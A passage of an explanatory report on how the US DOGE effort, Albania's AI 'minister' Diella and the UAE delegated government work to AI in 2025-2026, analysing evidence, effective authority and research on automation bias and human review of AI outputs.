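# Government AI Adoption Drives of 2025: What DOGE, Albania's AI Minister and the UAE Delegated to AI

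## What the three governments announced

In 2025 the governments of the United States, Albania and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each announced that artificial intelligence (AI) would take on core government work. In Washington a new cost-cutting body used language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to screen regulations, contracts, grants and staff. Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot the title of minister and promised that it would control public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts. The UAE's Cabinet said that AI would help to write the country's laws, and a year later its prime minister said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, would run half of the government's operations.

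### From January 2025 to late 2026

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was not a government department, which only Congress can establish. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed the U.S. Digital Service, an existing White House technology unit, the U.S. DOGE Service. It also created a temporary organization within the service to carry out an 18-month agenda and close on 4 July 2026. Every agency head had to form a DOGE Team of at least four employees, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer, and give the DOGE Service access to all unclassified records and computer systems. The stated purpose was to modernize federal technology.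 The order does not mention AI, and it gave the DOGE Teams an advisory role while leaving agency heads' legal powers unchanged.

Later orders called for the cuts. In February 2025, Trump told agencies to prepare large layoffs, look for regulations to repeal, and review their contracts and grants for termination, with some role for the DOGE Teams in each case, according to *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 30 days to review all of its contracts, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The amount of reading and the short deadline help explain why DOGE staff turned to software to process the documents.

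It was never quite clear who was in charge of DOGE. Trump said in February 2025 that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led it, but officially Musk was a senior adviser to the president and Amy Gleason was the acting administrator of the DOGE Service. Musk left in May 2025. GAO counted 206 people who held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and the end of January 2026, at least 128 of whom had left by the end of that period. The count excludes team members who worked only for an agency.

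On 14 April 2025 the UAE's Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into the drafting and review of laws. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the new office would connect all federal and local laws with court rulings and public services in a single system, which would regularly suggest changes to legislation. The government promised that this would make the legislative process up to 70 percent faster.

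Albania followed on 11 September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, a virtual assistant that had helped citizens use the government's e-Albania portal since January (Dawn, 2025). Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to the Reuters report in The Star, *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The promised result was "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", as quoted in Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025).

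In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" any more as a centralized entity. Fortune (2025), relaying the Reuters report, noted that DOGE's charter had eight months left and that Kupor's office had absorbed many of its functions. Kupor also wrote in a public post that DOGE might no longer have "centralized leadership" but that its principles were alive and well. The DOGE Service called the Reuters story "misinformation", arguing that the executive order was still in effect. The dispute is mostly about which body the name refers to. Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team* (2025) cites a source familiar with the service who said the temporary organization had one or two people left, while the older technology team around it still had about 50 employees and continued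 its ordinary projects. Many of the people who had made the cuts had left government with Musk or moved to posts inside agencies.

DOGE had stopped working as a separate, centrally led body by November 2025, and the temporary organization legally expired on 4 July 2026. The DOGE Service, which had no end date, remained in place. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted nearly two dozen people still in government who had come in through DOGE's hiring or vetting. DOGE claimed savings of $215 billion, against an initial target of $2 trillion, and Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026) notes that its published receipts do not fully document even the smaller figure. The White House budget director, Russ Vought, said he had no plans for a closing report, so no official account of what DOGE did with AI is expected.

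The UAE went further. On 23 April 2026, Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* reported that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, had said half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. According to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, the Cabinet approved a strategy for doing so and a shared platform called FedAI in late November 2026, and the government named the platform's first 17 partners.

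### What a language model does with a text

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model gives a high probability to the correct next word or piece of a word. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings of answers makes it follow instructions. The model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

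DOGE staff sorted grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funder of scholarship, by asking ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and run to fewer than 120 characters. The model's answer therefore depended on how probable "Yes" and "No" each were as the next word after the question and the grant description. Because the question didn't define DEI, those probabilities depended on how people use the term in the model's training text. The words "at all" also set a low bar for "Yes", and a different phrasing could have moved borderline grants to the other side.

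Unless the model works through the case in writing before it answers, the short explanation after its verdict is a likely continuation of the "Yes." it has already written. The explanation may be accurate, but it is not a record of how the model reached the verdict. An official who reads it as one will think they have checked the verdict more thoroughly than they have.

A language model drafts a document by prediction, just as it produces shorter text. When asked for a regulation, it produces text with the structure and vocabulary of the regulations in its training data, and if the user also supplies the statute, the draft will usually follow it. But the basic process doesn't check the finished sentences against the facts. The output tends to be true because accurate writing is common in the training data and the prompt often contains the facts. When a fact is rare or missing, or the document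 is hard to parse, the most likely continuation still has the right form, such as a dollar amount in a contract or a case name in a brief, but it may be wrong. These errors, usually called hallucinations, are as grammatical and confident in tone as accurate text, so the reader gets no warning.

DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia built a script at the Department of Veterans Affairs that used language models to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, but the script hallucinated the size of contracts, according to the ProPublica report excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The report describes the models as outdated and inexpensive. Better models make fewer such errors, especially when they can look things up, but they still make some, and reviewers are less likely to watch for rarer errors.

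A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The software around the model describes the available tools to it, such as searching a register, filling in a form or sending a letter. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Hetarth Patel, a vice president at the software company WebEngage, told Khaleej Times in *UAE’s 50% agentic AI goal explained* (2026) that an agent takes a goal, works out the steps, carries them out through the relevant systems and refers anything that needs a person to one. In *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, Mondal quotes Sheikh Mohammed as describing models that can run a series of actions "without human intervention".

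The practical difference is that an agent's false statement can become the input to its next step, or an entry in a state register, before anyone has seen it, while a chatbot's stays on a screen until somebody relies on it. Errors also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps is right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 67 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). Agents that check their own work do better than this. A builder can also make the software stop for an official's approval before any step that matters, but calling a system an "agent" doesn't show whether the builder has done so.

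### The evidence for each country

Most of what the public knows about these projects first came from government announcements. These are good evidence of what a government wants people to believe it will do. They are less reliable as a record of what it has done, because officials benefit from making bold claims and often describe future plans.

Leaked documents are somewhat better evidence because they were not written for the public, though they were still written to persuade someone. The Washington Post obtained a slide deck dated 1 July 2025 that describes DOGE's plan for an AI tool to help eliminate half of federal regulations. *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, published by beSpacific, reproduces part of the Post's report. According to the slides, the tool had completed "decisions" on more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. Three housing department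 employees confirmed to the Post only that an AI tool had reviewed regulations there and suggested edits or deletions. The slides alone cannot establish whether the tool made decisions or only suggested changes.

Court records are stronger evidence because witnesses testify under oath, the other side's lawyers question them, and the government has to hand over emails and files it would not have chosen to publish. For the lawsuits over the humanities grants, the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists transcripts of three depositions from January 2026, including those of DOGE employees Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh. It also lists internal emails, a keyword "Detection List" that Fox created, and a spreadsheet with notes by the endowment's staff. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were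 unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to end the funding, as PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reports. But a lawsuit covers one set of decisions at one agency, and a judge answers the legal questions the parties bring, which may not include how much weight anyone gave the AI's output.

Published code is the most direct evidence of what a system was instructed to do. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts for the veterans' contracts, and Lavingia posted the complete prompt on his personal page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, according to Orlando Advocate's copy of the report, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. Anyone can read the script's instructions for sorting contracts, and outside experts have done so. The code doesn't show what officials did with the list afterwards.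 Establishing that requires emails and testimony, and neither of the two best-documented American cases has all three kinds of evidence.

The United States has all of these kinds of evidence and an audit. However, GAO was examining jobs and ethics training rather than AI, and ten of the 25 agencies it asked had not supplied the information by late July 2026. Albania has much less: Rama's statements, a presidential decree and many press reports. The government had disclosed nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision when DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) appeared that October. A court case in Tirana concerns only the use of the actress Anila Bisha's face and voice. She is seeking €1 million because the government used them for the minister, when she had agreed only to their use for the portal's assistant, as Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες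 για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) recounts. The agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), is also under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). That investigation may eventually bring out documents about how tenders work in Albania, but so far the allegations are about people rather than the AI. For the UAE, the record consists almost entirely of official announcements and news reports that repeat them.

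DOGE's mistakes are the best known partly because American courts and reporters could get at the files. The lack of similar stories from Abu Dhabi doesn't show that the systems there work better, or that they exist in the form described. For all three countries, the question is which of these moves handed decisions to AI and which only looked as if they did. The evidence supports a confident answer for some of the American cases, but only a provisional one for much of the rest.

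## When a decision has been delegated to AI

Officials often sign decisions that someone else has in effect made. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains how this happens. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, actual control over the outcome, whoever signs. "Effective authority" is a clearer name for the latter, since formal authority also has real legal force.

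Their model has a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them. The boss learns what they are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and either can raise the odds by putting in more effort. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. When she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. When only he is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss can look properly into one case in ten and the subordinate is informed in nine cases out of ten, she has formal authority over every case, but he decides 81 percent of them and she decides 10 percent. In the other 9 percent, neither knows enough to act.

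The model also explains why a sensible boss may stop checking. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort. B is the value to her of her favourite project, and α is the average fraction of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite. Each extra unit of E raises her payoff by B(1 − eα), before the cost of effort. The better informed and more like-minded the subordinate is, the less she gains from checking him. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgent deadlines shift effective authority to the subordinate, because the boss has less time to inform herself.

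Most of this carries over if the boss is an official and the subordinate is a language model, except for one assumption. In the 1997 model, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend no project, which is part of why the boss can reasonably approve his proposals unread. A language model often answers anyway, as one did when it hallucinated contract values at the Department of Veterans Affairs. An official who approves its output unread therefore takes a risk that the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model does not.

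Aghion and Tirole define delegation as a transfer of formal authority, which gives the subordinate a right to decide that the boss cannot override. Few uses of AI would meet that definition, since an agency can easily keep a human signature on each decision. A definition based on effective authority is more useful. Delegation to AI then means that an AI system's output settles, or largely settles, a decision that a public official used to make.

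One way to test whether an output settles a decision is to imagine the opposite output in an otherwise identical case. If changing a "Yes" to a "No" would have saved a grant, the output decided that grant. If the change would have mattered only in the closest cases, the output was advice. An "arrangement" is a regular way of working, so carelessly relying on the software once doesn't count as delegation. The decision must also be one that an official used to make, which excludes jobs that nobody did before the software arrived.

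### Assistance, fixed rules and symbolic action

People often confuse delegation with assistance, in which AI prepares material and a person decides. An official who asks AI to summarize a long contract, reads the parts that matter and then decides is using it for assistance. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because the material influences the decision. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, put policy questions to chatbots and found that details of the prompt, such as a minister's name, could reverse the position that the chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". An official who reads only that briefing may have unknowingly settled the policy by how she worded the prompt. The AI is only assisting her if she has some other way to learn about the subject.

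Automating a fixed rule does not delegate a decision. When a tax office's software adds a set fine to a late return, the legislature has already made the decision and the program does the arithmetic. No official had any discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes, so there was nothing to delegate. DOGE's question about whether a grant related "at all" to DEI was not a fixed rule, because somebody had to judge what DEI covered. Many systems combine fixed rules with judgment. If a language model reads a letter to decide whether an applicant had a good excuse for filing late, and ordinary software then waives or charges the fine, the agency has delegated the judgment about the excuse.

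Some government acts are mainly symbolic. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that much of what governments do reassures the public while leaving the distribution of money and power roughly unchanged. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar pattern, which they called decoupling. Organizations adopt offices, titles and procedures that outsiders regard as modern and rational, but keep them separate from the daily work, which goes on as before. Symbolic delegation applies the same pattern to AI, with a government giving a system a title or a public role without letting it settle any decision. Diella, Albania's AI minister, is the obvious candidate.

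Decoupling can also hide real delegation. An agency may require a person to review every output and sign a form, but if the outputs go through unread, the review is ceremonial and the AI system has the effective authority.

### Five questions to put to any case

Official announcements rarely distinguish between these arrangements. Five questions help to do so.

1. Is the system in use on real decisions? A launch event, a slide deck or a trial on old files settles nothing for anyone. Good evidence would be a dated decision in which the system's output played a part.
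2. Whose act has legal effect? A statute, a decree or a signature usually gives the answer, which identifies the holder of formal authority. It is the easiest of these facts to establish, and it reveals little about who actually chose.
3. Does the output stand unless someone intervenes? If contracts on the model's list end automatically on Friday, a busy official who does nothing has accepted the list. If an official must write out each cancellation, doing nothing keeps the contract alive.
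4. Do reviewers have the time, information and power to reject the output? Human review is an official's check of an output before it takes effect, and it is real only if the official has all three. A reviewer with a free week but no access to the contract cannot check much. Neither can one whose superiors have already announced how many contracts must go.
5. How often do they reject it? A reviewer who approves a thousand outputs in a row either has an excellent system or isn't checking.

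If the system isn't used for real decisions, the delegation is at most planned or symbolic, and the other answers hardly matter. For a system in daily use, the rejection rate is easy to misread, though it looks like the most objective evidence available because an agency can count rejections.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an agency has a language model sort 1,000 contracts into "keep" and "cancel" and gives two reviewers 40 hours each to check the results. If only one reviewer checks each contract, that allows 4.8 minutes per contract, which is enough to read a summary and a few pages but hardly enough to phone the office that depends on the contract.

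Suppose a model gives verdicts on 1,000 contracts, and officials with adequate time and no model would have disagreed with 200 of them. Reviewers reverse 40 of those 200 verdicts and no others. The model's verdict therefore stands in 160 of the 200 disputed cases, or 80 percent, even though a human signs all 1,000 decisions. On the other 800 contracts, officials would have agreed with the model, so it makes no difference who decides.

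The agency's records would show only the 40 reversals, a rate of 4 percent, which is consistent with very different divisions of authority between the model and the reviewers. If unaided officials would have disagreed with the model's verdict on just 50 contracts, 40 reversals would mean that the verdict stood in 10 of the 50 disputes, or 20 percent, and the reviewers were firmly in charge. In general, the share of disputes in which the model's verdict stands is 1 − R/D, where R is the number of reversals and D is the number of cases in which unaided officials would have disagreed with the model. An agency can count R but almost never knows D, because once an official has seen the model's verdict, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it.

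An agency could estimate D by asking officials to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's verdicts. If they read 100 of the 1,000 contracts and disagree with the model on 20, then D probably lies between about 120 and 280 (a 95 percent range), and the model's share between about 67 and 86 percent. That would be precise enough to be useful, but if a proper reading takes an hour, the sample would take 100 hours, more than the 80 hours the agency allowed for the entire review. An agency that turned to AI to save time is unlikely to spend that long. Inserting some deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how many the reviewers catch would take less time, though this measures only whether they notice the planted errors.

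Even a good estimate of the share needs careful reading. Two officials reviewing the same contract also disagree with each other, so part of D is ordinary human variation. The share also measures only who prevailed, and a model that wins 80 percent of disputes might be right in those cases.

### Do officials defer to AI advice?

In experiments, researchers can make a comparison that agency records lack, by showing the AI's advice to some people and withholding it from others. They often test for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system while discounting evidence against it.

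The best-known earlier study of public decisions, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), did not find that people were more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert in any of its three experiments. The experiments took place in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

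The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear among the civil servants, who took part shortly after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, had a result compatible with selective adherence. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment.

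These findings are evidence against the idea that officials obey a computer because it is a computer. They are weaker evidence about effective authority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with expert advice, and people who follow both equally often may still follow both most of the time. Their participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, whereas a reviewer with 4.8 minutes may never find it.

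Researchers have found more deference in some recent experiments with language-model advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help clients with benefits such as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent across participants.

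The suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49 percent in the control group to about 70 percent. But on the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38 percent in the control group. On the easy questions, which most of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about two-thirds. So caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own were misled by the chatbot roughly two times in three. The invented agency could not observe this kind of share. Only four questions counted as easy, so this fraction is rough.

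The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following around 70 percent of its suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality. They also rejected a lot of correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65 percent. A reasonable rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of good review, since reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs. The caseworkers were nonprofit staff rather than officials with the power to grant or refuse benefits, and 37 percent of them failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in the main results because caseworkers are distracted in real work too.

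Deference can also give people a bias they did not have. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people screened job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, they followed them about 90 percent of the time. The Dutch participants, by contrast, accepted advice that fitted an existing stereotype.

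One popular remedy is to attach a reason to each recommendation, so that the reviewer has something to check. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals, either alone, with bare AI recommendations, or with recommendations and a written rationale. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), says that the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and that 72 of the evaluators were experts. Under a heavy workload, the rationales increased reliance on the AI, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. The evaluators seem to have let the fluent rationales replace their own thinking. The Dutch police experiment found no effect of explanations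 on trust, so the result may depend on how rushed people are and how well they know the subject.

Training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the general public and found the cadets better calibrated in their views of AI and less prone to automation bias. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the teaching and how much from the kind of person West Point admits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review, notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. On this evidence, governments are most tempted to use a language model in about the worst setting for independent judgment, when people who don't know the subject have to screen long documents quickly.

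### Green's critique of human oversight

Many laws nevertheless treat a human reviewer as the main protection against bad algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

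Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape because any nominal human involvement satisfies its wording. Officials who do have discretion often override algorithms when they shouldn't. American judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The policies that call for "meaningful" review don't define it, and the explanations they recommend can make people trust wrong outputs more. The underlying problem is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms their staff in some respect, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

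His more original claim is that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence. If it may, he says, the court still had to address the doubts about accuracy and fairness that had led it to insist on judicial discretion.

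The rules also shift blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the department disciplined the detective. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the department's leaders should have been held accountable for deciding to use it.

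The main reply is that people sometimes do catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow the score when the one shown was a mistaken estimate. Green himself mentions this result as an exception, and it is an important one because these were experienced staff doing real work, with their own information about the case. Human review also leaves someone to question afterwards. Lawyers could take sworn testimony from the DOGE employees who had handled the humanities grants, which they could not have done with ChatGPT.

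The food stamp experiment partly supports each side. Caseworkers with a chatbot did much better than those without one. But those whose chatbot was 96 to 100 percent accurate scored only 76 percent, so their review made the answers less accurate overall. Green seems right to criticize rules that accept any signature as a safeguard. His general claim about what people can do is weaker, since the hotline staff did better under better conditions. He partly allows for this, saying that how much good design and training could achieve is an open empirical question.

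He also doesn't want governments to drop human review and trust the algorithm. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that its planned form of review works, and win public approval. One design he considers promising has reviewers record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output. An agency that did this would also learn how often its officials disagree with the system, the number missing from the worked example, but it would lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

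## Reviewing and drafting regulations with AI in the United States

DOGE's review of federal regulations reversed the order that Green considers promising, in which staff write down their own view before they see the software's. Staff received a spreadsheet that already contained a language model's verdict on each rule, and anyone who wanted to keep a rule marked for deletion had to explain why.

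Two presidential orders created the demand for such a tool. On 31 January 2025, Trump told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issued a new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A few weeks later, Executive Order 14219, whose text The Jackpot reproduces, gave agency heads 60 days to review all their regulations with their DOGE Team leads and identify those that were unlawful or against the national interest.

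### The plan of July 2025

The leaked slides of 1 July 2025 gave the figures behind DOGE's plan. JL (2025) reposted the Washington Post's report on them as *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government Regulations*. DOGE counted about 200,000 federal regulations. It estimated that statutes required 38 percent of them, agencies needed another 12 percent for their own purposes, and the remaining half, about 100,000, could be eliminated.

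Each agency would draw up its list in less than four weeks and finish by 1 September. DOGE would then combine the lists into a single "delete list", according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. Under the timetable in Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, agencies would write the proposed repeals in September, get White House approval in October and issue final rules in November and December. Half of all federal rules would be gone by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

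DOGE almost certainly counted each numbered section of the Code of Federal Regulations as a "regulation" in this plan. It estimated that repealing 100,000 regulations by ordinary methods would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each, and a later version of the presentation gives its estimates in hours per "regulatory section". A section can be as short as a one-sentence definition, and a single rule, in the usual sense of something an agency issues on one day, often creates or amends dozens of them. The target was still enormous, since the code ran to 190,260 pages in 2023, according to the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026).

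In the slides, DOGE also claimed that the economy would gain $3.3 trillion a year. The Post could not determine how DOGE had calculated its figures, and the Cato Institute, which generally favors deregulation, wrote that the $3.3 trillion figure looked logically flawed.

### How the tool handled a rule

DOGE associates developed the software at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which has also provided the fullest account of it. HUD released a file of guides and slides to Democracy Forward, a legal group that sued HUD and three other agencies for records on AI and deregulation. The news outlet the Lever reported on the file in April 2026, in an article that also appeared in Jacobin as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). According to the article's opening, officials planned to let the software write new federal statutes, but the file concerns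 only regulations, which agencies write under statutes that Congress has passed.

HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describes a tool named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, with the slogan "AI solution for regulation extermination". The tool worked through the regulatory code one section at a time. For each section, it looked up the statutes cited as legal authority for that section and for the larger part containing it, fetched their text from the House of Representatives' online edition of federal law, and gave it to the language model. This design was sensible because a model is less likely to invent a statute when it is given the text. But the model received only the cited statutes, so if another law required the section, the model had no text showing that requirement.

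The main question was whether a statute required the section. The model answered YES or NO in a column headed "Statutorily Required", with an explanation. HUD did not release the full instructions for this answer, which were more than 8,000 words long, but it did release nine criteria for finding fault with a regulation. DOGE had derived them from Executive Order 14219 and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how courts read statutes. Four of the criteria are legal, such as whether a section lacks a clear basis in the "best reading" of its statute. The three policy criteria are whether the section costs private parties more than it appears to benefit the public, holds back innovation or economic development, or unduly burdens businesses. The other two cover sections that merely repeat the statute and sections that classify people by race.

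The policy criteria covered much more than the question at the top of the column. HUD listed statutes among the model's inputs but no data on costs or benefits, so the model would have had to rely on its training to find that a rule cost too much. The criteria also left little room for a regulation to pass, since a section could fail either for exceeding its statute or for adding nothing to it.

Staff in the relevant program office then went through the spreadsheet, which had one row per section, and marked each section AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. They could exclude a section if, for example, another rulemaking already covered it. In the sections that remained, they reviewed the individual clauses the software had marked for deletion. The guide's illustrations come from farm rules, including a clause that fines sugar processors three times the market value of whatever they sell above their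 quota. This suggests DOGE had at least tried the tool on another department's regulations.

The guide told reviewers that deletion was "the default case". Reviewers who agreed with a deletion only had to select AGREE. They had to write three or four sentences on why a section was essential if they wanted to keep it against the software's advice, but only one sentence if they wanted to delete a section the software would have kept. The spreadsheet had columns for recording whether the policy and legal reviews were complete, but the guide said the AI application did not refer to them, and nothing in the guide suggests that the software would have refused to draft a repeal nobody had reviewed.

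DOGE repeatedly assured staff in its slides that agency teams would "make all the decisions". The teams did have formal authority, but how much control they had in practice depended on how many rows a reviewer had to get through and how much work it took to object. DOGE had made objecting the option on the sheet that took the most work.

### From spreadsheet to final rule

Once staff had finished, they would upload the spreadsheet and receive a marked-up copy of the regulation. They would also receive drafts of a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment, and a direct final rule, a faster form for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The software would work the reviewers' explanations into the text. Agency lawyers would then edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules.

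After the comment period, the tool would group comments that made the same argument and summarize each group. Lawyers would choose the arguments that belonged in the final rule, and a draft would arrive by email within minutes.

According to HUD's slides, drafting the proposal would take half an hour per section instead of ten hours, as would drafting the final rule. Analyzing and answering more than 100,000 comments would take 12 minutes instead of ten hours. The ten-hour starting point is hard to believe, because for a rule with one section it would allow about a third of a second per comment. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official called the assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect", since this stage often took weeks even for rules that the department was trying to get out quickly. FedScoop reports the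 claimed saving on comments as a cut from 36 hours to 2.4, but those numbers match the slides' total for repealing a section from start to finish.

### The trials at two agencies

HUD's public housing office learned of the project on 18 April 2025, in an email saying that a "DOGE team" would use AI to look for discrepancies between the office's regulations and the underlying statutes. In its July slides, DOGE claimed to have made "decisions" on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. A HUD spokesperson denied that the department had completed any decisions and said the process was "far from final". Both accounts can be true if DOGE counted a filled-in row as a decision. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* went further than either, reporting that DOGE had deleted the rules.

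Neither the slides nor the Post's report gives the number of people who filled in the rows, though it matters a great deal. Reviewing 1,083 sections in two weeks, at an hour each, would take about 14 people working full time. Three people would have about 13 minutes per section, which is not long to compare a regulation with a statute.

At least one reviewer found mistakes. The employee told the Post that the software flagged several places where the regulation's drafters had supposedly misunderstood the law, and that the software was sometimes wrong. In a couple of places, it flagged a regulation as going outside the statute when, on the employee's reading, the regulation was correct. This is one anonymous person's account, and the file HUD released contains instructions and promotional slides rather than staff assessments, so neither provides an error rate. The model had the right statute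 but misread it, so better access to documents would not fix the problem. Reviewers can catch such errors only by reading the statute themselves, which is the work the tool was supposed to save them.

The claim about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, is less well supported. According to the slides, the tool had written "100% of deregulations" there, meaning that it had drafted every repeal the bureau was preparing. Some websites misread this to mean that the AI had marked all of the bureau's rules for deletion. The bureau did not answer the Post's questions, and the Post could not confirm that the bureau had used AI at all.

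### Why a flagged rule stays in force

In DOGE's spreadsheet, a rule was marked for deletion unless someone objected, but by law a regulation remains binding until the agency has finished repealing it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 treats the repeal of a rule as a form of rulemaking, so the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them, and publish a final rule that explains its reasons and answers the significant objections. Anyone the repeal harms can usually sue, and a court can strike down the repeal as arbitrary.

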